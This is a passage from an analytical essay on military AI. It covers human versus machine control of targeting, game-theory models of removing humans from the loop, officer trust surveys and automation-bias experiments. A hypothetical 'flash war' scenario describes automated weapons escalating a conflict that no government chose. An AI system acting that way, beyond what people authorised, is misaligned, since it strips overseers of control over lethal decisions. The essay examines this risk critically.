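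Lindsay has kept to the theory. In The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, he argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations using them, and that the United States could use AI in that campaign only after decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled personnel. This may well be true, but even if a targeting system can't run without its engineers and analysts, they don't necessarily control what it recommends and may have little say over any particular strike.

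### How tactical automation affects strategy

Under Goldfarb and Lindsay's grid, an army can automate one task and reserve another for people. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, doubts that the tasks stay separate. The US Air Force officer John Boyd described decisions in combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Armies often conclude from Boyd's work that the faster side wins. Johnson stresses orientation, the step at which people interpret what they observe in light of experience, culture and politics, and considers narrow AI unable to do it.

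Johnson concludes that confining AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects. The US Army writers who want machines to direct only tactics concede that a squad's actions can have strategic effects. Johnson also describes how AI could produce these effects through the chain of command.

Software filters the information that reaches an officer, who may not know what it left out, so the machine's prediction becomes harder to separate from the human's judgement. Junior leaders must then judge the software as well as the situation. The US Marine general Charles Krulak called such people "strategic corporals" because their small decisions can have large political consequences. Johnson suggests that under pressure they might ignore the software or alter its settings without permission. Live feeds also tempt senior commanders to direct small units from far away and become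 "tactical generals". Their subordinates get less practice at making decisions and cope badly when the enemy jams the link.

The island state's war could go wrong if software labels a coastguard cutter as a missile boat and a general in the capital sees the symbol and orders a strike. The lieutenant at the battery can see civilians on the deck but assumes that the general knows something more, and fires. The government now has a diplomatic crisis, although AI played no part in its strategy.

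Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which holds that people on the spot need freedom to improvise when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee. The theory also holds that a system needs central control when one step follows another too quickly for improvisation. These needs conflict in a system with both features, and Johnson expects AI-assisted command to be such a system.

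Johnson's description of algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated" is outdated, because current models can take new instructions and look up new information. Tactical mistakes also affected strategy long before AI, so the theory needs evidence that software makes them more frequent or harder to contain. It would be weaker if armies with highly automated units confined their mistakes to the battlefield as often as other armies did.

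### The race for speed

Even commanders who value human judgement may give it up if waiting for it loses battles. Sparrow and Henschke rely on this pressure when they forecast minotaurs. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. In Work's version of the argument, machines could replace human judgement even if they made worse decisions, as long as their speed more than made up for it.

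Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, quotes Chen Hanghui of China's Army Command College, who foresees a "singularity" at which people can no longer follow the battle and must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre adds that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because a commander can manage only a few subordinate units, usually three to five, while software could coordinate thousands of drones directly. An army that fought this way might not need its middle ranks, and people would set goals and supervise from a distance. Scharre thinks this change would probably take decades, if it happens at all.

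One fear is a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading algorithms react to one another and send prices tumbling. Suppose two drone patrols meet over a strait. One drone swerves to avoid a collision, and the other side's software classifies the swerve as an attack and fires. The first side's network marks the launch site as hostile and strikes it. That strike meets the other side's conditions for attacking airfields. Every program has followed its rules, but neither government has decided to escalate.

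Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too fast. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that trading algorithms work within a regulated market, while military systems would face adversaries in far less structured conditions.

The analogy with trading is limited because a trade finishes inside a computer, while missiles take minutes to arrive, ships take days, and launchers run out of ammunition. These delays give people some chance to step in. Cyberattacks have fewer physical delays, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there. Armies also have a selfish reason for caution. The political scientist Michael Horowitz observes in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory.

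### Keeping or removing humans as a two-player game

Whether rivalry must push people out depends on what each side gains by removing them. In this example, two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better. In the first table, machine errors don't reduce either state's payoff.

| No cost from machine errors | B keeps humans | B removes humans |
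|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A removes humans** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its people, A gets 10 by removing its own and 8 by keeping them. If B removes its people, A gets 4 by removing its own and 0 by keeping them. A therefore does better by removing its people, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 4 although both would get 8 if they both kept their people. A promise to keep humans would not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

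Now suppose that a state that does not require human approval loses 3 points through machine errors, such as shooting down its own aircraft or starting fights it did not want.

| Machine errors cost 3 | B keeps humans | B removes humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **A removes humans** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better to keep its people if B keeps its own (8 points against 7), but still does better to remove them if B removes its own (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If each side trusts the other enough, both can keep humans and neither is tempted to cheat. With these numbers, A should keep its people if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. At exactly 50 per cent, both choices average 4 points.

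The loss from errors determines which game the states are playing. Below 2 points the game is a prisoner's dilemma, between 2 and 4 it is an assurance game, and above 4 each state should keep humans in control whatever the other does. More reliable machines can therefore make human control harder to sustain. If the loss fell from 3 points to 2.5, A would need to be 75 per cent confident, rather than 50, that B would keep humans in control, and below 2 no amount of confidence would be enough.

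Governments act on the errors they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes "hype periods", when people overrate a technology, and later "trust gaps", when they underrate it. If errors actually subtracted 3 points but both governments expected them to subtract 1, both would remove their people and receive 1 point each instead of 8.

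Removing people from the loop could do a military serious harm in practice. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). It lost the use of a weapon as well as the aircraft. But people were formally in the loop both times, so the case is better evidence of the harm from misunderstanding automation than from removing people.

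Lindsay repeats a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the "Star Wars" missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But a missile shield would have to work the first time, in a war of 30 to 90 minutes, against targets and decoys that its designers had never seen.

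Errors may also increase with speed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as jammed communications, are also those where current models are most dangerously fragile and no human can act as a fail-safe. Removing people could therefore do the most harm in the situations where militaries have the most to gain from it.

Writers disagree about which game applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents a race for autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In the related debate over superintelligence, some of the work reviewed in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the race as a trust dilemma because it endangers the winner too. These classifications are mostly assumptions, and no one has measured the payoffs for weapons.

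Trust is also hard to build because rivals can hardly see from outside whether a human is approving attacks. A rival can count missile batteries but can't easily see which mode they are in, and a crew can switch modes in seconds. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would at least give rivals a forum for sharing information.

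Horowitz mainly argues that a country confident its nuclear forces would survive a first strike stands to lose less by being slow, so it has less reason to automate them dangerously. In the second table, this would raise A's payoff for keeping humans against a faster rival from 0 to, say, 5, and A would then keep humans whatever B did. The theory would look wrong if states with secure arsenals automated their nuclear decisions sooner than states with vulnerable ones.

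A's response to reliable evidence that B had kept its people could distinguish the two games. If A also expected errors to do serious harm, then under the assurance game, A would keep its own people, and removing them would be evidence against that model. If A kept its people even where errors would do little harm and removal gave a clear advantage, the prisoner's dilemma would be the wrong model. The speed theory as a whole would be weaker if forces that waited for human approval regularly beat faster ones, or if people lost control mainly over decisions that were not urgent.

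### More targets than people can review

People could lose control of decisions that are not urgent simply because there are too many to review. Suppose software proposes a thousand targets a day and a proper review of each takes 30 minutes. The reviews would take 500 hours a day. If each reviewer works eight hours a day, five days a week, that requires 63 reviewers on duty every day and about 88 on the payroll.

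If the force has only ten reviewers on duty, they can examine 160 targets properly. To get through the other 840, the force could bring in 53 more reviewers, cut each review to just under five minutes, or let the software approve the remaining targets. It could also choose not to strike them, although a commander may find that hard to justify to superiors who paid for the software.

Shortening review is the least conspicuous choice, because the rule that a human approves every strike stays in force. War on the Rocks calls the danger "compression risk" and cites reports from Gaza of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. At that rate, one person could approve all thousand targets in under six hours.

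The harm depends on how many mistakes the shorter reviews miss. Suppose 50 of the thousand targets are wrong. A half-hour review that catches 80 per cent of the mistakes lets ten through each day, while a five-minute review that catches 30 per cent lets 35 through. These percentages are also invented, but experiments with planted errors could measure the real rates.

The volume argument applies even against a slow enemy, since the target might be a warehouse that will still be there next month. It also exposes a gap in Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory. More predictions make human judgement more valuable, but they also leave less judgement for each prediction unless the army adds people to provide it.

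Better software might ease the problem by removing duplicates and laying out the evidence for each target. If it halved the review time without hiding mistakes, the work would fall to 250 hours, though reviewers would then depend on software to check software. The volume theory would be wrong if armies took on far more targets while the time per review and the share of errors caught stayed about the same.

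### Restraint when lawful targets are plentiful

Even an army that hired all 88 reviewers could become much more destructive. The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that armies show less restraint when they have an abundance of lawful targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that the law of war does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to do more.

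Software can remove part of that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might find 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Every strike might be lawful, and a person might review each one carefully, yet the total destruction could far exceed what was previously possible. Lushenko's oversight variable would not reflect this change, so a campaign that destroyed a city could still count as exemplary centaur warfare.

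Shereshevsky presents the argument as theoretical and worries most about wars between bitter enemies, where moral and practical restraint is already weak. One possible response is to tighten the rule of proportionality, which prohibits civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. For example, courts could presume that an AI-assisted strike was illegal if civilian harm passed a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that such a presumption might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

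Having more targets could also have the opposite effect. An army with 40 bombs a day and a thousand lawful targets could pick the 40 that mattered most and endangered the fewest civilians. Whether extra targets lead to more destruction or better choices depends partly on whether the army had been short of targets or short of bombs.

Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without the software. The case that the software erodes restraint would be weak if an army had used up its munitions just as quickly before adopting it, against a similar enemy and with similar aims, but such closely matched campaigns are rare.

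## Surveys of what soldiers trust and support

Minotaur warfare requires soldiers who will obey software, and mosaic warfare requires generals who will plan with it. Researchers have started asking members of the military what they think of such arrangements, mostly through survey experiments. Respondents read versions of a description that differ in one or more details, and researchers check whether the differences change their answers.

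In 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that US troops trusted aircraft with a pilot on board more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed this finding, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). The finding suggested that soldiers' trust depends on the situation as well as the machine, but it did not cover AI.

### A scenario for each outcome

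In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College and the US Naval War College, whose students include many of the country's future generals and admirals. Each officer read one of five scenarios, assigned at random. Four scenarios each described an AI-enhanced technology with a different combination of decision level and type of oversight, and the fifth, the baseline, specified neither. The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one (low) to five (high).

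Singleton warfare received the least trust and support, with average trust 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group and support 18.3 per cent lower. Trust in mosaic warfare was 10.5 per cent below the baseline. Support was highest for minotaur warfare, where it differed from the baseline by about 6.5 per cent and was apparently higher.

If officers in the baseline group had given an average trust rating of 3, the midpoint of the original scale, these percentages would mean averages of about 2.4 in the singleton group and about 2.7 in the mosaic group.

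Officers dislike the idea of an AI general, but Lushenko's figures don't show that they "consistently prefer human control" of AI, as Lushenko concludes. At the strategic level, officers trusted mosaic warfare, which has human oversight, more than singleton warfare, which has machine oversight. They trusted both less than the baseline, however, so "less distrust" describes the result better than a preference. At the tactical level, they supported minotaur warfare, where the machine has control, more than centaur warfare, where people do.

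The article doesn't give the number of officers who took part, which matters most for the minotaur figure. If the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the difference between two group averages would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points with 20 officers per group and about 0.3 with 100. A rise of 6.5 per cent from a baseline of 3 is only 0.2 points, and the margin would be that small only with about 200 officers per group, or 1,000 in all. The fall for singleton warfare, nearly 0.6 points, is much easier to distinguish from chance.

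Lushenko reports a statistically significant gap between support and trust within the minotaur group. Detecting that gap takes fewer people than detecting a difference between groups, because the same officers gave both ratings.

Because "machine oversight" has two meanings, it is also unclear what the officers thought they were supporting. An officer could support a drone that attacks on its own but refuse to obey a program that gives orders.

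The survey also found that officers trusted the technology more if they thought the United States had a moral obligation to use it abroad, or if they feared falling behind other countries. More educated officers trusted it less. Lushenko did not assign beliefs or education at random, so they may not be what caused the differences in trust. For example, officers who already trust AI may find it easier to believe that the country must not fall behind in using it.

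### How a conjoint experiment works

Lushenko ran a second survey at the same two colleges in the same month and published the full results in 2026 in *AI, trust, and the war room*. The survey was a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. The researcher shows people products with randomly chosen features and asks them to rate each product as a whole rather than each feature.

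Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The survey software then filled in nine attributes. The profile below is invented but uses values from the study.

| Attribute | Sample profile | Some other possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground-based | Aerial, space-based |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection, protection |
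| Precision | Maximum | Moderate, substantial |
| Autonomy | Full | Manual, or mixed between person and machine |
| Civilians killed | 20–22 | 0–2, 200–220 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | 200–220 | 0–2, 20–22 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Low, medium |
| Regulation | None | US, international |
| Another country that uses it | China | Russia, France, Israel |

An officer might give this system a 3 for trust, then give a 4 to a space-based system that relays messages under mixed control. Researchers can't isolate the effect of autonomy from those two ratings, because the systems also differ in many other ways. But the software draws every value at random, so over hundreds of profiles the fully autonomous systems will, on average, kill about as many civilians and be about as precise as those under mixed control. Any difference between the two groups' average ratings should therefore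 come from autonomy.

The method suits small groups of busy people because each person gives several ratings. Lushenko obtained usable answers from nearly 100 officers, who each rated nine profiles, giving more than 800 ratings. These ratings are not independent, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and Lushenko adjusted the statistics for this. Lushenko also showed each officer one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and the two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time.

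Random combinations can produce odd systems, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko acknowledges this but argues that military planners often have to work with incomplete and puzzling information.

### What raised and lowered officers' trust

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.25 equals one point on the original scale. The main effects are listed below in original points.

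| Change in the system | Effect on trust, in points out of five |
|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −1.2 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.4 |
| From mixed control to full autonomy | −0.4 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.4 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.3 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Several officers said they weighed the civilians killed against the soldiers saved. One would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. Officers trusted a system less when it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it helped the mission.

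The sizes of these effects depend partly on the values that Lushenko chose. The options for civilian deaths ranged from almost none to hundreds or more. Precision varied much less, if Lushenko kept the definitions from the public survey that the idea came from. That survey, reported in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), defined "moderate" precision as correct 85 per cent of the time and "maximum" as 99 per cent. A system that was right only half the time would probably have lost far more trust. So the table doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about autonomy.

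Autonomy affected officers' trust most when the system was lethal, and they trusted fully autonomous systems even less when those systems carried out strikes. But they also trusted purely manual systems less than those under mixed control, which is more evidence that they do not simply prefer human control. Officers seem to want a machine that does part of the work and a person who can take over.

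Service members' average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3.4 out of five, slightly above the neutral midpoint. Trust was the same for the least precise systems, and it fell below the midpoint, to about 2.9, only for the systems that killed the most civilians. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," and Lushenko describes service members as sceptical of AI, but the averages look more like mild trust that can be lost when results are bad.

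Regulation increased trust whether it was American or international, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Neither the platform nor the identity of the other country using the technology made a clear difference, although some officers wrote that they felt less confident when China had it. This seems to conflict with the first survey, where officers who feared falling behind trusted AI more. The conjoint result is better evidence about cause, because Lushenko assigned the rival at random. Officers who worry about an arms race may be more willing to trust AI in general, but telling them that China has a particular system doesn't make them trust it more.

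A larger problem is that the survey does not match the study's title and conclusions, which concern trust in AI for strategic decisions, the subject of mosaic and singleton warfare. The officers rated Army technologies described by platform, level of precision and, in some profiles, a mission to carry out strikes. No profile involved trusting a program's advice on whether to start or end a war. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko had presented the same survey as a study of working with machines on the battlefield, which is a more natural description.

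Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic tasks. Until someone does, the results apply mainly to the tactical half of the grid. A standard such as "few false targets" has no obvious equivalent for a program that advises a president to accept a ceasefire.

The profiles also told officers how each system had performed, including how many people it had killed. In practice, someone deciding whether to trust a new system doesn't know this yet. The survey may therefore have recorded some approval of good results as trust.

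### Cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become US officers. Nearly 500 completed it, giving more than 4,000 ratings. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that picked out wrong targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

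This may be because the cadets belong to a generation that is comfortable with AI, in which case they would carry this attitude into senior command. Or it may be because they lack experience, in which case they would grow more cautious once they had seen a targeting error. Comparing young and old people at one moment can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to follow the same cadets through their careers.

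*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. It used the four-part typology, so it bears more directly on the outcomes than the conjoint survey does. In the podcast with Henschke, Lushenko said the research found that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. In 2026, Lushenko cited the article as evidence that service members don't want to hand decisions over entirely to machines.

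If training can produce trust in machine direction, an army that wanted minotaurs could overcome its soldiers' reluctance within a few years by training new recruits. But a one-off survey can't show that training works. Researchers would have to compare cadets who had received the training with similar cadets who had not. Sparrow also warned against treating young people's familiarity with computers as wisdom. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or they may have stopped noticing its faults.

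### Officers outside the United States

Finnish researchers Turunen and Keinonen asked about minotaur warfare more directly in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 officers who responded, 69 per cent of those invited, had roughly ten to fifteen years of service. One statement in the survey was that advanced AI could run narrowly defined operations by itself, "including giving orders to soldiers". Officers were asked to assume that this was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

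In their comments, many officers insisted that people must keep responsibility, above all for lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to humans. Others accepted a narrow form of minotaur warfare, since they thought a machine could issue an order as well as a person could when there was practically no alternative to the action.

The numerical answers are hard to interpret because the statement was about whether AI *could* do this, not whether it *should*. An officer might agree that AI will be able to command a platoon and still be appalled by the idea.

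Another statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Turunen and Keinonen report a significant change in the autumn of 2025, when most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible. Officers argued that limits would only give the enemy an advantage. The researchers didn't test the change statistically, and the two years involved different students, so part of it could come from who was on the course. Still, it is one of the few signs of how officers' views have changed since 2023. Finland's long border with Russia gives its officers a reason to worry about falling behind.

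Overall, the Finnish officers strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks if people stayed involved. Turunen and Keinonen call this a human "on the loop", but in some of the comments they summarise, officers said that the human should always have the last word, which would put a person *in* the loop. An army could keep a human on the loop with a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, but many of these officers would then feel that it had ignored their condition.

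Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a 2019 survey of officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Turunen and Keinonen observe that the Finnish, Australian and American respondents wanted people involved in decisions and trusted a system more when they understood how it worked. They caution that the surveys used different questions and different kinds of respondents.

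Lushenko's British evidence that the American findings may apply in other countries is weaker than it first appears. It comes from a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, the officers used a similar set of considerations to judge AI at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. But the study's title describes its subject as human augmentation, meaning the enhancement of soldiers' own abilities, and calls the work exploratory. The ethical concerns may overlap, but an officer's view of an implant or a drug is poor evidence of whether that officer would follow a campaign plan produced by a program.

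### Why support can exceed trust

In the first war-college survey, officers supported minotaur warfare more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". The term comes from the survey of 1,008 US citizens by Kreps and colleagues, including Lushenko. That survey covered armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. The gap between support and trust was especially clear for police surveillance.

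Kreps and colleagues found four beliefs that helped to explain why people support AI they don't trust:

- Other people are using it, so holding back means missing out.
- Its benefits outweigh its risks.
- It does the work more efficiently.
- Later versions will be more trustworthy.

Each of these beliefs has a clear military equivalent. The belief about missing out, for example, corresponds to the Finnish officers' argument that limits on AI would help the enemy. However, Kreps and colleagues did not assign the beliefs at random. They measured them after respondents had read about the technology, so some people may have supported it first and found reasons afterwards.

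The gap between trust and support is less paradoxical than its name suggests, because trust concerns whether a system will perform as expected, while support depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose a base can stop 40 per cent of incoming drones with its existing guns and 70 per cent with a new AI-directed system. A sensible commander would not trust the new system to protect the base, since three in ten drones would still get through, but would have good reason to support buying it.

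Lushenko surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes and found what he calls a "legitimacy paradox", in which chaplains considered a use of drones legitimate but supported it less strongly. An officer could similarly trust a system to perform flawlessly but oppose it on moral grounds.

Military life may widen the gap between support and trust. In the podcast, Lushenko said that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because the top leadership describes AI as decisive for staying ahead of an adversary. An officer who doubts a favoured programme may admit this to a colleague in private but still tick "support" on a survey. If this explanation is right, the support ratings partly measure what officers think the institution expects. Making a survey anonymous reduces the pressure to give the expected answer but doesn't remove it.

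*Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), the notice for a talk by Lushenko at the Australian National University, attributes the paradox to perceived benefits and an expectation of human oversight. The expectation of human oversight fits the minotaur result badly, because that scenario specified machine oversight. It could explain the support only if officers ignored that part of the scenario or assumed that a human would step in anyway. In either case, they would have been rating something closer to centaur warfare.

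The researchers also define trust differently. Kreps and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to a technology because it seems to share one's intentions or values. Lushenko's first war-college study defines it as a belief that the technology will perform reliably, and the conjoint study defines it as a *decision to use* the technology because of that belief. Under the last definition, trust is very close to support, and a respondent who sees only the word "trust" could have any of the three in mind.

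### What surveys can predict

These surveys are limited as forecasts because their respondents aren't typical of the armed forces. Lushenko describes the war-college officers as a convenience sample, meaning people who are easy for a researcher to reach, and says they don't represent the US military as a whole. The two surveys of American officers drew on the same colleges in the same month, so their agreement on some points is weaker evidence than agreement between surveys of two separate populations.

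Lushenko presents the sample as a hard test because older, experienced officers may be inclined to distrust AI. This argument applies only to results that show support. If these officers still support minotaur warfare, younger soldiers might well support it more. But their distrust of an AI general is expected if they are inclined to distrust AI, so it reveals little about everyone else.

The systems were also hypothetical. Lushenko acknowledges that the conjoint survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. A questionnaire filled in at a college can't show whether an officer under those conditions would rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation or refuse to consider it.

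Most of the American answers date from late 2023, and the technology and its use have changed a great deal since then. US forces have used AI in a major campaign against Iran, and officers who took part might answer quite differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction. The Finnish officers became keener on AI, but Lushenko cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined as users encountered its errors.

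People's preferences may not predict what they do, either. War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, published an article arguing that the US military makes unrealistic assumptions about how people will behave alongside fast machines. According to the article, people struggling to keep up will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to AI or change a system's settings without permission. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it is compatible with everything the officers said. An officer who sincerely wants human oversight may still approve forty targets in ten minutes because another forty are waiting.

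Officers also don't get to vote on which systems their army uses. The conjoint respondents preferred that a person share control, but in 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, told a government symposium "I don't think that's possible anymore" about having a person approve each decision an autonomous system makes (The Washington Times, 2024). Institutions also have concerns that trust ratings don't measure. *AI Won't Replace the General* (Alan Turing Institute, 2025), a British study based partly on interviews with defence practitioners and legal experts, lists legal accountability and the role of private companies among the difficulties of bringing AI into battlefield command.

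Attitudes are probably a better predictor of how people will use a system than of whether an army will buy it. Lushenko points out that users who distrust a machine can intervene in its decisions so often that they lose its intended benefits. Senior officers also have some freedom to decide how their units train with new technology. An army could therefore buy software designed to direct its soldiers and find that platoon leaders treat its orders as suggestions. To detect this, researchers would need to survey the same units before they received the software and again after a year of using it, then compare the answers with records of how often the soldiers obeyed.

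## Experiments on whether people correct the machine

The distinction between human and machine oversight matters little in practice unless human overseers catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test whether they do by giving people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and recording how they respond.

### Two ways to misuse advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it.

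| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **Person rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the evidence, or may have seen that it contradicted the machine and deferred anyway. More vigilance would help in the first case but not in the second.

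The table leaves out errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated aid missed events it failed to flag, while people without the aid caught most of them.

The best-known work on algorithm aversion is by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who asked people in 2015 to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

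An experiment has to measure both how often people accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, because a person can avoid one error by committing the other. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who rejects one in five at random would reject 10 wrong ones and 190 correct ones. A second officer checks the evidence and rejects 40 wrong ones and 20 correct ones. Counting only refusals, 200 for the first officer and 60 for the second, would make the careless officer look more independent.

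### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on features such as wing shape. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft.

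After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so slightly more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. When the adviser was well tested, they switched most often for a human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm, perhaps because they expected a half-trained program to be better than a half-trained person.

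Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance changes with a person's background in AI. People with the least background switched in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

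The curve is plausible but doesn't prove that a little knowledge causes automation bias. The switching rate includes switches to the right answer as well as the wrong one, so it measures reliance in general. The researchers also couldn't assign people a background in AI, and few participants had much. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### The same test at West Point

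In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and they published the results in 2026. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
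| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, overall | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Didn't follow right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The switching rates are inconsistent. An overall rate should lie between the rates for the two kinds of adviser, but the cadets' overall rate of 14 per cent is higher than both, and the civilians' overall rate is also higher than both of theirs. The overall rates come from the paper's summary tables, which count every change of answer in any round with advice. The rates for each kind of adviser come from the text and are about half as large for both groups. The most likely explanation is that they count only some of the changes, such as those towards wrong advice,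 but still divide by all the rounds. By either measure, cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians.

The rates for following wrong advice are also easy to misread, because they are shares of all the easier rounds analysed, including those where the advice was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated error rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

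Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. It made hardly any difference to the cadets whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm (6.1 per cent against 6.5). A good overseer should behave this way, because a testing record is better evidence of reliability than whether the adviser is a machine.

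The researchers suggest that training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they leave the cause open. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, when guessing would have scored about 50, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. The cadets' error rate is also based on only 20 mistakes.

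The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. If 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four in nine of those included AI advice, there would be 1,560 such rounds, close to the 1,592 the researchers analysed. But the advice would have contradicted a person's first answer in only about half of them, so the count probably includes many rounds where the person was already right and had no reason to switch, which isn't algorithm aversion. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

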